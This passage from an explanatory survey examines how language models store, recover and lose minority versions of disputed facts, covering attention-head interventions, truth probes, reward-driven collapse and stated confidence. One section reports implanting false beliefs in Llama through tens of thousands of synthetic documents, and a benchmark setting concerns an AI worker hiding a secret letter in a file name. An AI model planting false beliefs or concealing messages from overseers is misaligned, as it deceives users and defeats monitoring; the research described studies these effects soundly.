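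The DynamicQA results don't come from disagreements in the models' original training text either. Pham and colleagues further trained the models on 2,000 passages from that dataset, after replacing the answer in 1,000 of them with a rival one. Amplifying specialised heads switched 56% to 87% of these answers, but removing specialised heads switched only 20% to 51%. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers, possibly because real names, such as those of film directors, also appear in many other texts the models were trained on.

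### Why this says little about minority versions

The planted versions were evenly matched. Each had one biography, and each won about half the time. The models had also been trained on them very recently and many times, with 40 passes through the biographies for GPT-2 XL. If the split was about 64/36, the losing version still had more than a third of the probability, and a few sampled replies would probably have revealed it. The interventions therefore show where two strong versions compete, but not that a weak one can be recovered.

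A version that appears in 5% of the texts could behave differently. If the capacity argument described earlier is right, a model short of space will drop the minority version first, and then no intervention can amplify it because the model never stored it. Repeating the experiment at 70/30, 90/10 and 99/1 would show whether the switch rate falls gradually or drops to zero at some ratio. Pham and colleagues didn't vary the ratio, and they intervened only on attention heads, although earlier research suggests that the feed-forward blocks are involved in recalling facts.

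The paper also looked for a circuit that handles conflicts in general, by selecting heads that ranked among the top 30 for at least half of the people. Each model had 5 to 27 such heads. Patching them from the twin switched 5% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 33% to 52% in the other models. On DynamicQA, it switched only 3% to 29%. The paper concludes that separate circuits probably retrieve each version and that the stronger signal determines the answer, but it notes that better search methods might still find a shared circuit.

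A researcher could monitor attention heads for signs that a fact is disputed if every conflict passed through the same ones. But if each version has its own retrieval path, the network may contain two answers and nothing that marks them as contradictory.

### Answers that a model stores but hardly ever gives

Questions about real facts provide better evidence that a model can store an answer it almost never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three post-trained models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They tested how well different scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

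Some of the scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of an answer or the probability that the model would call it true. The other came from a linear probe applied to the model's activations after it had processed a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions, most of which the model could already answer. The probe ranked answers better than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its advantage over the best output-based score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama 3 to 57% in Gemma 2.

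One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each attempt would be missing from all 1,000 less than 1% of the time, so these answers must have been extremely improbable. A minority version could therefore be recoverable from activations even when repeated sampling is very unlikely to produce it.

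It is unclear whether this happens to minority versions, because Gekhman and colleagues deliberately chose questions with a single clear answer and didn't count how often the training text gave each candidate. The texts about the Volvo B58 may well agree with each other, and BMW's high probability may come from interference by texts about its B58 engine rather than from disagreement about the Volvo.

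A probe also needs a list of candidate answers to score. When the researchers used one to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. When they added the missing correct answers to the list, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Someone who already suspects 1872 can use a probe to score that year, but the probe can't generate it. Because the probe is trained to identify correct answers, it may also give the minority year a low score even if the model stores that year.

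In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of this hidden knowledge depends on the prompt. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave models the original article up to the point where the answer appears. If a model usually completed the text correctly, they counted the fact as encoded. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without step-by-step reasoning, these models failed to consistently answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of the facts.

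Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely viewed articles and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the rarely viewed articles, compared with 84.6% from the popular ones. When models designed for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly. So a model might recover an obscure source's version if the prompt closely resembled that source, as the experiments on source cues also suggest.

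The result doesn't directly apply to disputed facts, because Calderon and colleagues used a web search to discard any question that returned more than one answer. Their test also requires a model to be right in more than half of its gradable replies. A minority version with a probability of 30% would fail that test even though the model stores it. A fairer test for the composer would supply the opening of a text that gives 1872 and check whether the model then assigns 1872 a higher probability than it does with other texts about him.

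### Whether new training erases the older version

When sources change their account of a fact, later training text may contradict what a model has already learned. *ConflictBank* and *Layer of Truth* showed that new text can change which answer the model gives, but the model may still store the answer it doesn't give.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested 24 false claims. For each one, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In tests with fewer synthetic documents, models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 of them.

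After the synthetic training, a probe trained to distinguish true from false statements on unrelated subjects mostly classified the new claim as true and the old fact as false. The exceptions were statements that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The inverted classification shows which version the model currently treats as true, not whether that version has displaced the other in the model's parameters. The probe gave similarly inverted results when Slocum and colleagues only stated the false claim in the prompt, and a prompt can't erase anything from the parameters. A more informative test would compare the old fact with a falsehood that no text had asserted. If a model trained to give 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes still represented 350°F differently from 400°F, some trace of the old fact would remain.

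The models' behaviour suggests that traces of the older version can survive. In one reasoning transcript, Qwen3 mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but concluded that 450°F was best. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text. The task affected whether the older version appeared.

Claims learned in training are nevertheless more stable than claims supplied in a prompt. Models kept most of them when told to disregard recent training and answer from common sense, and also after a four-turn debate with another model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts supplied in the prompt and found that they gave these up under pressure more readily than facts learned from synthetic documents.

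Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and searched for any linear pattern that separated the false ones from true statements. The probe identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Its successes may not show that the model represents a contradiction, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text and the probe may have detected that difference instead.

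### What frequency does to a version's representation

A version can be present in a network and still be hard to read out. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how the clarity of stored facts depends on the training text. For some kinds of fact, a simple formula approximates what the network does between the subject and the answer:

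o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the middle-layer vector for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer, such as "trumpet". The matrix W and vector b are the same for every musician. To test the formula, the researchers use it to edit the subject's vector so that the model should name another musician's instrument, then count how often it does.

Across about two dozen kinds of fact, the success of edits correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Edits worked more than 90% of the time once a subject and its answer had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter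 OLMo. How early in training the model reached that number made no difference.

If the same relationship held for each individual version, rarely stated ones would be hard to recover. The composer's 1872 birth year might appear in 30 texts, far below any of these thresholds, and a linear probe could miss it even if the network stored it in some less regular form. But this inference is open to doubt, because the thresholds are averages over a whole kind of fact, and all subjects of that kind share one formula. Birth years are very common in text, so the network might represent even an obscure composer's birth year clearly. Merullo and colleagues didn't compare competing answers for the same subject.

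They did show that how well the linear formula works can be used to estimate how often a term appeared in the training text. A statistical model using this measure estimated the frequency much better than one using the language model's probabilities and accuracy. In principle, a researcher could try to estimate the counts for 1871 and 1872 this way when the corpus is secret. However, the estimates are only approximate, so they may not reliably detect a 70/30 split, in which one count is just 2.3 times the other.

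### Whether "true" means more than "usual"

Interpreting a truth probe, which seems a natural tool for finding disputed facts, requires knowing how the network came to represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) traces this process step by step in a small example. Each training sequence has two subjects, each followed by an answer, such as two countries with their capitals. In most sequences both answers are correct, and in the rest both are random.

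A model can better predict the second subject's answer if it infers from the first subject's answer whether the sequence is truthful. With many possible answers, the improvement approaches the entropy of the true/false split, which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. They memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 steps a linear probe could suddenly separate the two kinds of sequence.

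The network compares the answer it has memorised with the one in the text. When they match, the vectors for the two answers partly cancel, leaving a smaller vector than when they differ. A later rescaling step turns this difference in size into a difference that a linear probe can read. The network then predicts the second answer in the text more confidently if the first matched what it had memorised.

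Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters shows related behaviour. When two false statements preceded a question about a person's language, the model assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Evidence that false statements cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues use news articles in which annotators marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. The events marked as not having happened do cluster, but this doesn't show that false statements do, because an article can correctly report that a strike didn't take place.

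In this account, "true" means the most frequent answer for the subject in training. Because most texts give 1871 as the composer's birth year, a probe that reads this signal would probably classify 1872 as false, even if 1872 is correct. This is an inference, since the experiment never gives a subject two recurring answers.

A simplified version of the comparison shows what might happen if it did. Suppose the mismatch is the sum of squared differences between the model's predicted probabilities and a prediction that gives the stated year a probability of 1. The table compares a model that has learned the 70/30 dispute with one that has learned nothing about the composer and spreads its probability evenly across 50 possible years.

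| Year in the statement | Mismatch, learned dispute | Mismatch, no knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 1872 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1873 | 1.58 | 0.98 |

A probe that read only the statement about 1872 would get 0.98 in both cases, so it couldn't tell a minority version from an unknown one. Testing several years would reveal the difference, but so would the output probabilities, from which these numbers come. Because the signal depends only on those probabilities, it can't separate the two composers from Vienna or Graz either.

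Adding a third category to "true" and "false" doesn't necessarily separate disputed statements from unknown ones. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) provides statements labelled true, false or neither, where "neither" means the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough. If the required support is 80%, a statement with 70% support and 30% for its negation counts as neither, as do facts the model has never encountered. If the required support is 30%, the same statement counts as both true and false. Separating the two would require a fourth category for statements with substantial support on both sides.

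### Looking for a separate sign of dispute

A network's activations could still contain evidence that a fact is disputed, even if its output doesn't. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes four places to measure uncertainty: the contributions of individual components, the vector they add up to, the probabilities of tokens and the probabilities of meanings. Each can be computed from the one before, and each step discards information. For example, two vectors that differ only in length give the same token probabilities, because the network rescales the vector before computing them. A network could therefore, in theory, mark disputed facts with longer vectors without changing its answers.

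To test how much useful information the later steps lose, Liang and colleagues trained probes at all four points to predict whether three models' answers were right. For the post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the scores on TriviaQA were 0.910 for components, 0.908 for their sum, 0.884 for token probabilities and 0.871 for meanings, where 0.5 is chance. In Llama 3.1, all four scores were between 0.88 and 0.90. The activations therefore add a little to what sampled answers already show.

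In the Qwen model, reading the summed vector helped most when the model was confident and wrong. This is encouraging for cases of collapse, where the output looks certain and only the activations could reveal a problem. But these probes predict errors rather than disagreement in the training text, so they would flag a confident error about a fact on which all texts agree and should not flag a confident majority answer that happens to be right.

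Neither the probes in these studies nor the near-chance probes that Tomov and colleagues trained on AmbigQA\* clearly separate disputed facts from unknown ones. None was trained on examples in which researchers controlled both how much the texts disagreed and how well the model had learned them.

Pham and colleagues' invented people come close to providing such examples, since half have contradictory biographies and half don't. Researchers would also need a third group of people whom the texts mention too rarely for the model to learn their university. They could then choose disputed and unknown cases with the same output probabilities and train a probe to tell them apart. The probe would have to work on people and kinds of fact absent from its training, since otherwise it might only have memorised which names had two biographies.

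## What post-training does to the spread and what models say about their confidence

Most people use post-trained models, not base models. Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training with the same loss on example replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The grader may be a person, a second network that predicts people's preferences, or a program that compares the reply with an answer key. A model that learned the 70/30 split perfectly from its training text can lose it at this stage.

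### Why rewards favour a single answer

Suppose the answer key gives the composer's birth year as 1871, so 1871 earns a reward of 1 and 1872 earns 0. If the model answers 1871 with probability q, its average reward is q, which is highest at q = 1. Next-token training would push q back towards 0.7 because three in ten of its texts give 1872, but reward training doesn't use those texts.

Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities, multiplied by a number β. For the composer, training then maximises

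J(q) = q − β [q ln(q/0.7) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.3)]

Setting the slope to zero gives ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(0.7/0.3) + 1/β. For any set of replies, if p₀(y) is the starting probability of reply y and r(y) is its reward, the best new probability is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. With β = 0.25, the reward multiplies the odds of 1871 by exp(4), or about 55. Odds of 7 to 3 become about 127 to 1, and the probability of 1871 rises from 70% to 99.2%.

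| β | Probability of 1871 if the key has 1871 | Probability of 1872 if the key has 1872 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.99% |

The last column shows that rewards can also make the minority version dominant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) may describe an example. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but reinforcement learning from human feedback improved its score a lot. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the post-training data contained the test questions.

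Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that if training rewards correctness and nothing keeps the distribution spread out, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct reply. This is too strong, because if the answer key accepts both years, any split of probability between them earns the full reward. Their argument shows that complete collapse is one optimal outcome, and that it is unavoidable only when a single reply earns the reward. With the KL penalty and equal rewards for both years, the best split remains 70/30.

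The formula applies to questions that the developers grade, and they are unlikely to grade one about an obscure composer, but the effect can probably spread to other questions. Ma and colleagues point out that a network's probabilities change gradually as the prompt changes, so extreme confidence on one question carries over to similar ones, where the answer may be wrong. The experiment on OLMo 2's stated year also supports this, because post-training made the model's answers more uniform even after van Adrichem and colleagues removed every example containing a year.

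### Divided graders and familiar answers

Rewards can sharpen a distribution even when the graders are as divided as the texts, because the same split counts twice, once in the starting probabilities and once in the rewards. Suppose 70% of graders accept only 1871 and 30% accept only 1872. The average rewards are then 0.7 and 0.3, a difference of 0.4. With β = 0.25, this difference multiplies the odds of 1871 by exp(1.6), or about 5, and raises its probability from 70% to 92%.

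Graders may also prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as a reply's real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under a base model. The best distribution is then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If two replies are equally good, the bias raises their starting odds to the power γ, just as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ would.

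To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. On average, people still gave higher helpfulness ratings to the reply that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.25, γ is 3.28, which turns a 70/30 split between equally good replies into 94/6.

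That figure is only a rough guide to factual disputes, because the HelpSteer replies differ in both wording and content. "He was born in 1871" and "He was born in 1872" are equally fluent, and few graders will find either year more familiar. Typicality bias should matter more when one version is widely known, such as the claim that Banting discovered insulin.

### Rewards for calibration, abstention and both sides

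Developers can also reward a model for reporting uncertainty. Suppose it must add a confidence c to its answer, and the grader subtracts (c − z)² from the reward, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty is known as the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest at c = p. A model that expects to be right 70% of the time does best by stating 70%.

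But p is the rate at which answers match the key, not the share of texts that give those answers. In the earlier example where the texts split 70/30 but the majority version was right on 90% of the facts, the best confidence to state is 90%. The output "1871, 90% confident" would then be well calibrated, but it wouldn't show the user that three in ten texts give another year.

If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer, answering has a positive expected reward only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A model that is 70% likely to be right should abstain, but the user then learns neither year.

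Depending on the scoring rule, the same training method can also make a model present both versions often or almost never. Suppose 2% of the starting model's replies mention both years, and only these earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.25, training raises their share to 53%. If the grader instead gives full credit for "1871" alone and half credit for mentioning both, their share falls from 2% to 0.4%.

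Researchers have measured these effects mostly in mathematics. When Ma and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for correct solutions, its average confidence on a mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Two earlier methods that add a calibration reward reduced the overconfidence but lowered accuracy.

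Ma and colleagues trace this trade-off to a conflict between the goals of correctness and calibration. If a model's right answers tend to be its more confident ones, training that makes them more common also raises its average confidence, which worsens calibration if the model is already overconfident. They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the tokens of the solution and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. They compare the stated confidence partly with the share of correct replies in a sampled batch. This reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary reward training.

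This method might not preserve a dispute. At the start, about 70% of the sampled replies about the composer would match an answer key that gives 1871, so the target for stated confidence would be near 70%. As the correctness reward pushed the answers towards 1871, that share would rise towards 100%, and the stated confidence should rise with it.

The form of the reward also matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes, some favouring overconfidence and others underconfidence, and finds that models tend to shift in the direction the reward favours. Even a reward for calibration may not make confidence follow difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after such training, average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a harder set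 of mathematics problems, although the success rate was 39.1% lower. The paper attributes this to the model's tendency, already present before reward training, to state the same few confidence values. Fine-tuning on varied confidence targets before reward training improved results with five reward methods.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* drew attention to the problem by showing that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became much less so after post-training. The report compares the model only before and after post-training, so it can't show which stage made calibration worse.

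Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two models trained from it, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers instead of option letters. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the other had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the reply that graders preferred in each pair. The base and supervised models were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was not. This fits the theory, because cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true proportions, and the DPO objective is not.

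Many of the wider set of post-trained models were overconfident, and more accurate models weren't reliably better calibrated than their accuracy alone would imply. But when the models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems.

The closest evidence on changing facts is the MuLan comparison described earlier, in which Llama-2 Chat was far more confident than accurate and base Llama-2 was not. Collapse could produce this overconfidence, but so could a model settling on one of its guesses about a fact it never learned. These studies don't show whether post-training took probability from a minority version in the training text or from other guesses.

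### The loss of varied answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how each stage of post-training affects variety in Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B. The models continued poems and were scored on how much their replies to the same prompt differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, and the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

More than half of the lost variety therefore came from a stage that still uses the next-token loss. This is consistent with frequency matching if the example replies vary less than web text, because the model would then be matching a narrower distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. It finds that supervised fine-tuning isn't biased towards collapse, that some models start out too varied, and that fine-tuning can move models towards the target from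 either side.

The chat format may also narrow the replies. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's reduce variety in open-ended writing, even at high temperatures. The format could therefore act like the source cues described earlier, by selecting the kind of reply that usually follows it. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) cites a study that traced the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning in some models and preference training in others, and found that changes in decoding alone couldn't reverse it.

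A different prompt can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask the model for several replies with a probability for each. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a particular joke when the prompt requests one joke and a spread of jokes when it requests a distribution. After DPO, the Tülu model still had about two thirds of the base model's variety on the poem task with this method, compared with 24% with ordinary prompts.

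In one of their tests, models repeatedly asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. When asked for a distribution over all the states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' relative frequencies in RedPajama, a public training corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12 after averaging ten attempts. The model may have remembered how often texts mention each state, or it may have estimated the numbers from population and fame, which influence how often people write about a state. Asking for an obscure person's birth year would be a harder test, because general knowledge gives no reason to favour 1871 over 1872.

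Asking a model for possible birth years with probabilities might therefore lead it to give 1872 again, but it might also produce years that no text contains. Zhang and colleagues found that almost all the answers remained correct. However, each of those questions had at least 20 correct answers, enough to fill a long list, while the composer has only two attested birth years.

### How models state their confidence

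The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for an answer and a percentage in the same reply. A user can also ask for several candidate answers with a percentage for each, or ask in a second turn how likely the first answer is to be right. In a related method, the user asks the model whether the answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True", which requires access to the model's output probabilities.

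A model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates any other text. The tokens in "90%" have their own probabilities, which depend on how people write about confidence and on which replies earned rewards. Nothing in the network's design makes the stated number equal the probability the model assigned to 1871. The two can also differ because the output probability describes how often the model will say 1871, while the stated confidence is supposed to describe how likely 1871 is to be right.

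In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared 15 confidence measures on 12,000 questions. Each question asked for one answer but had one, two, four or six correct ones, such as the winners of an award in a given period. The table shows averages for the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent.

| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
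|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 94.8 | 92.3 |
| Confidence stated alongside other candidates | 81.9 | 56.9 |
| Confidence stated in a second turn | 63.6 | 54.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| Agreement among sampled replies | 51.3 | 35.9 |

When a question has more correct answers, accuracy rises but the model's replies agree less often. In one example, 18 of 20 replies correctly name a headache drug, but six say acetaminophen and twelve say ibuprofen. Measuring confidence by agreement gives acetaminophen only 30%, although it is a correct answer. Agreement fell by 15 points in the 70B model and by 6 in the 8B version, probably because the larger model knows more of the answers.

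The model's stated confidence hardly changed and was far above its accuracy. On questions with one correct answer, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 58% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with 80% for agreement. Stated confidence that stays above 90% whether the model is right or wrong is unlikely to reveal a 70/30 split in the training text. Asking for several candidate answers seems more promising, because the model then has to divide its confidence among them.

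Wang, Ni and colleagues correct the underconfidence by adding up the probabilities of the different sampled answers instead of using only the largest. This works for the headache drug question, because both answers are right. For the composer question, it would add 0.70 for 1871 to 0.30 for 1872 and report near-complete confidence, even though at least one of the years must be wrong. A system that uses this method must therefore first check whether the answers can all be right.

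Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found similar overconfidence in nine now-old models. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4o was right 35% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.45. One model answered, with 93% confidence, that Geoffrey Hinton had won an award that went to Michio Sugeno. On an easier trivia set, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time and its calibration error was 0.07.

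Chhikara then listed the correct answer in the prompt with three false alternatives. GPT-4o's calibration error on SimpleQA fell to 0.04, which the paper links to the finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But accuracy also rose to 73%, because the prompt now included the correct answer. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, adding the error to the accuracy gives an average stated confidence of about 80% with or without the alternatives. Most of the improvement would then come from better answers rather than from lower confidence. On the trivia set, GPT-4o's calibration became slightly worse with the alternatives listed.

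*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that post-trained models are overconfident specifically when they judge answers they wrote themselves. Asking the model in a second turn to check its answer of 1871 is therefore not an independent check.

### What uncertainty words mean

When models express uncertainty in their replies, they usually do so in words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. People's ratings put "impossible" at 0, "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. The researchers then prompted models to use such expressions in their answers and tested whether people's ratings of the expressions predicted which answers were right.

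The values predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o's words predicted errors better than semantic entropy on a set of science questions, but worse than chance on grade-school mathematics. Duan and colleagues conclude that models use words such as "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do. They also found that smaller models used a narrower range of expressions.

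To correct this, they fit a new value for each expression, based on how often a model's answers are right when it uses that expression. These values may partly reflect how easy the questions are. If a model gets 95% of a test right, even the answers it calls "possible" will mostly be correct, so the fitted value for "possible" will be high. That value could be much too high for questions about obscure birth years. A reader who sees "possibly 1871" therefore can't convert the word into a reliable probability, or tell whether the doubt comes from conflicting sources or from a gap in what the model learned.

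### Reproducing known probabilities

Stated confidence is easier to judge when the correct probability is known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a card. In conversation, both models could describe the correct probabilities. But when asked to flip a coin, both gave "heads" a probability of about 1.0, and telling them the coin was fair changed this by less than 0.01. Both answered "4" every time they rolled the die.

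The coin example shows that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still not sample from it. Similarly, a model that always answers 1871 for the composer might mention both years when asked whether sources disagree. However, the experiment included no base models, so it doesn't show that post-training caused the mismatch. It also used only five samples per prompt. Some of the DeepSeek figures look unreliable, because at the reported probabilities of 0.3 to 0.6 for "4", ten fours in a row would occur less than once in 5,000 attempts.

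*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the probabilities models state on harder problems. In its three simulated settings, a model predicts whether a journal accepts a paper, whether a company defaults on its debts, or whether an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name. The model reads a short memo that leaves out some of the relevant facts, and the simulation's rules determine the exact probability of the outcome.

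In the third setting, for example, half the time the worker hides the secret letter by placing it at a fixed position in the name. The memo may reveal only that the secret letter is one of eight. If one of those eight appears at that position, the chance of that particular letter being there was 1 in 8 if the worker hid the secret and 1 in 26 if not. The exact probability that the worker hid it is therefore (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/26), or 76.5%.

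Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 solved examples in each of three settings and measured the KL divergence between the exact and stated probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two. More examples didn't always help. On paper acceptance, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.199 nats with no examples to 0.411 with 50. In the composer example, where the correct figure is 70%, stating 92% would give a divergence of about 0.2, and stating 96.4% would give about 0.41. Jev, a model built to output probabilities for decisions, improved from 0.248 to 0.203 with the same examples.

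These results concern probabilities that a model must work out from a prompt. Recovering a 70/30 split from training text is a different task because the model can't see the texts when it answers, so a model could do well on one task and badly on the other.

### Ranges instead of single figures

"50% Vienna" fits both composers, so a single figure can't distinguish them. A model could instead describe the possible shares of sources that give Vienna. It could say about half for the composer whose sources are evenly split between Vienna and Graz, and either all or none for the composer it knows nothing about.

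*ProbabilityBench* includes a test of how well such distributions over probabilities can be learned, using fitted statistical predictors rather than language models that state ranges. The predictors learn from several outcomes for the same case, as in the pair training described earlier. With few outcomes per case, they could fit the observed proportions well and still be far from the true distribution of probabilities.

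An example with two answers per question shows why. Suppose every composer's sources are evenly split between Vienna and Graz, so the true share for Vienna is always 50%. If we draw two sources at random for each composer, the observed share for Vienna will be 100% about a quarter of the time, 0% about a quarter of the time and 50% otherwise. The composers will seem to differ even though their true shares are the same. Dai and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as they added outcomes. A model trained to state ranges from only two sources per fact could therefore make its ranges too wide unless the training corrects for this.

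### Famous controversies and obscure contradictions

Post-trained models often mention disputes when asked about them. Nearly all the replies about disputed inventions in Guey and colleagues' study did so, as did GPT-4's Russian-language reply about Crimea. A model could come to do this in two ways. It may have learned to give balanced replies to questions about certain subjects, either from texts that describe the controversy or from graders who rewarded balance. Or its training may have left it with divided probabilities about the particular fact, which lead it to express doubt.

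The two explanations make different predictions. If a model has learned a habit tied to subjects, it should give balanced replies about calculus and Crimea, whatever the proportions in the training text, and a plain "1871" for the composer. If its doubt comes from the texts, it should also be unsure about the composer, and its doubt should be greater when the texts are split 50/50 than when they are split 95/5. The results on inventions and territories fit either explanation, because these disputes are both famous and present in the training text. After post-training, OLMo 2 often refuses to answer questions about regularly changing facts. This looks more like a habit, because a model can learn to refuse from the type of question alone.

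Ordinary grading gives developers little chance to teach the second kind of doubt. A grader can reward balance on Crimea because the dispute is well known, but a grader who checks the composer in one reference book will see only one year. The grading rules that Chhikara used allow hedging but count a reply as wrong if it contains contradictions or misleading speculation. Under such rules, a grader could reject "1871, though some sources give 1872" but would accept "1871".

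None of these studies of stated confidence tests an obscure fact on which the training texts are known to conflict. Wang, Ni and colleagues use questions whose answers are all correct, the SimpleQA questions each have one verified answer, and *ProbabilityBench* supplies its evidence in the prompt. These studies therefore leave open whether a model would lower its stated confidence for the composer, or mention 1872 without being asked.

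Researchers could test this by adding texts that disagree about the birth years of invented composers to the training data before post-training. The texts would split 50/50, 70/30, 95/5 or 100/0 on a composer's birth year, mention every composer equally often, and never describe any of the years as disputed. If the model states the same confidence for all four groups, then even if it hedges carefully about Crimea, its doubt doesn't come from disagreement in the texts.
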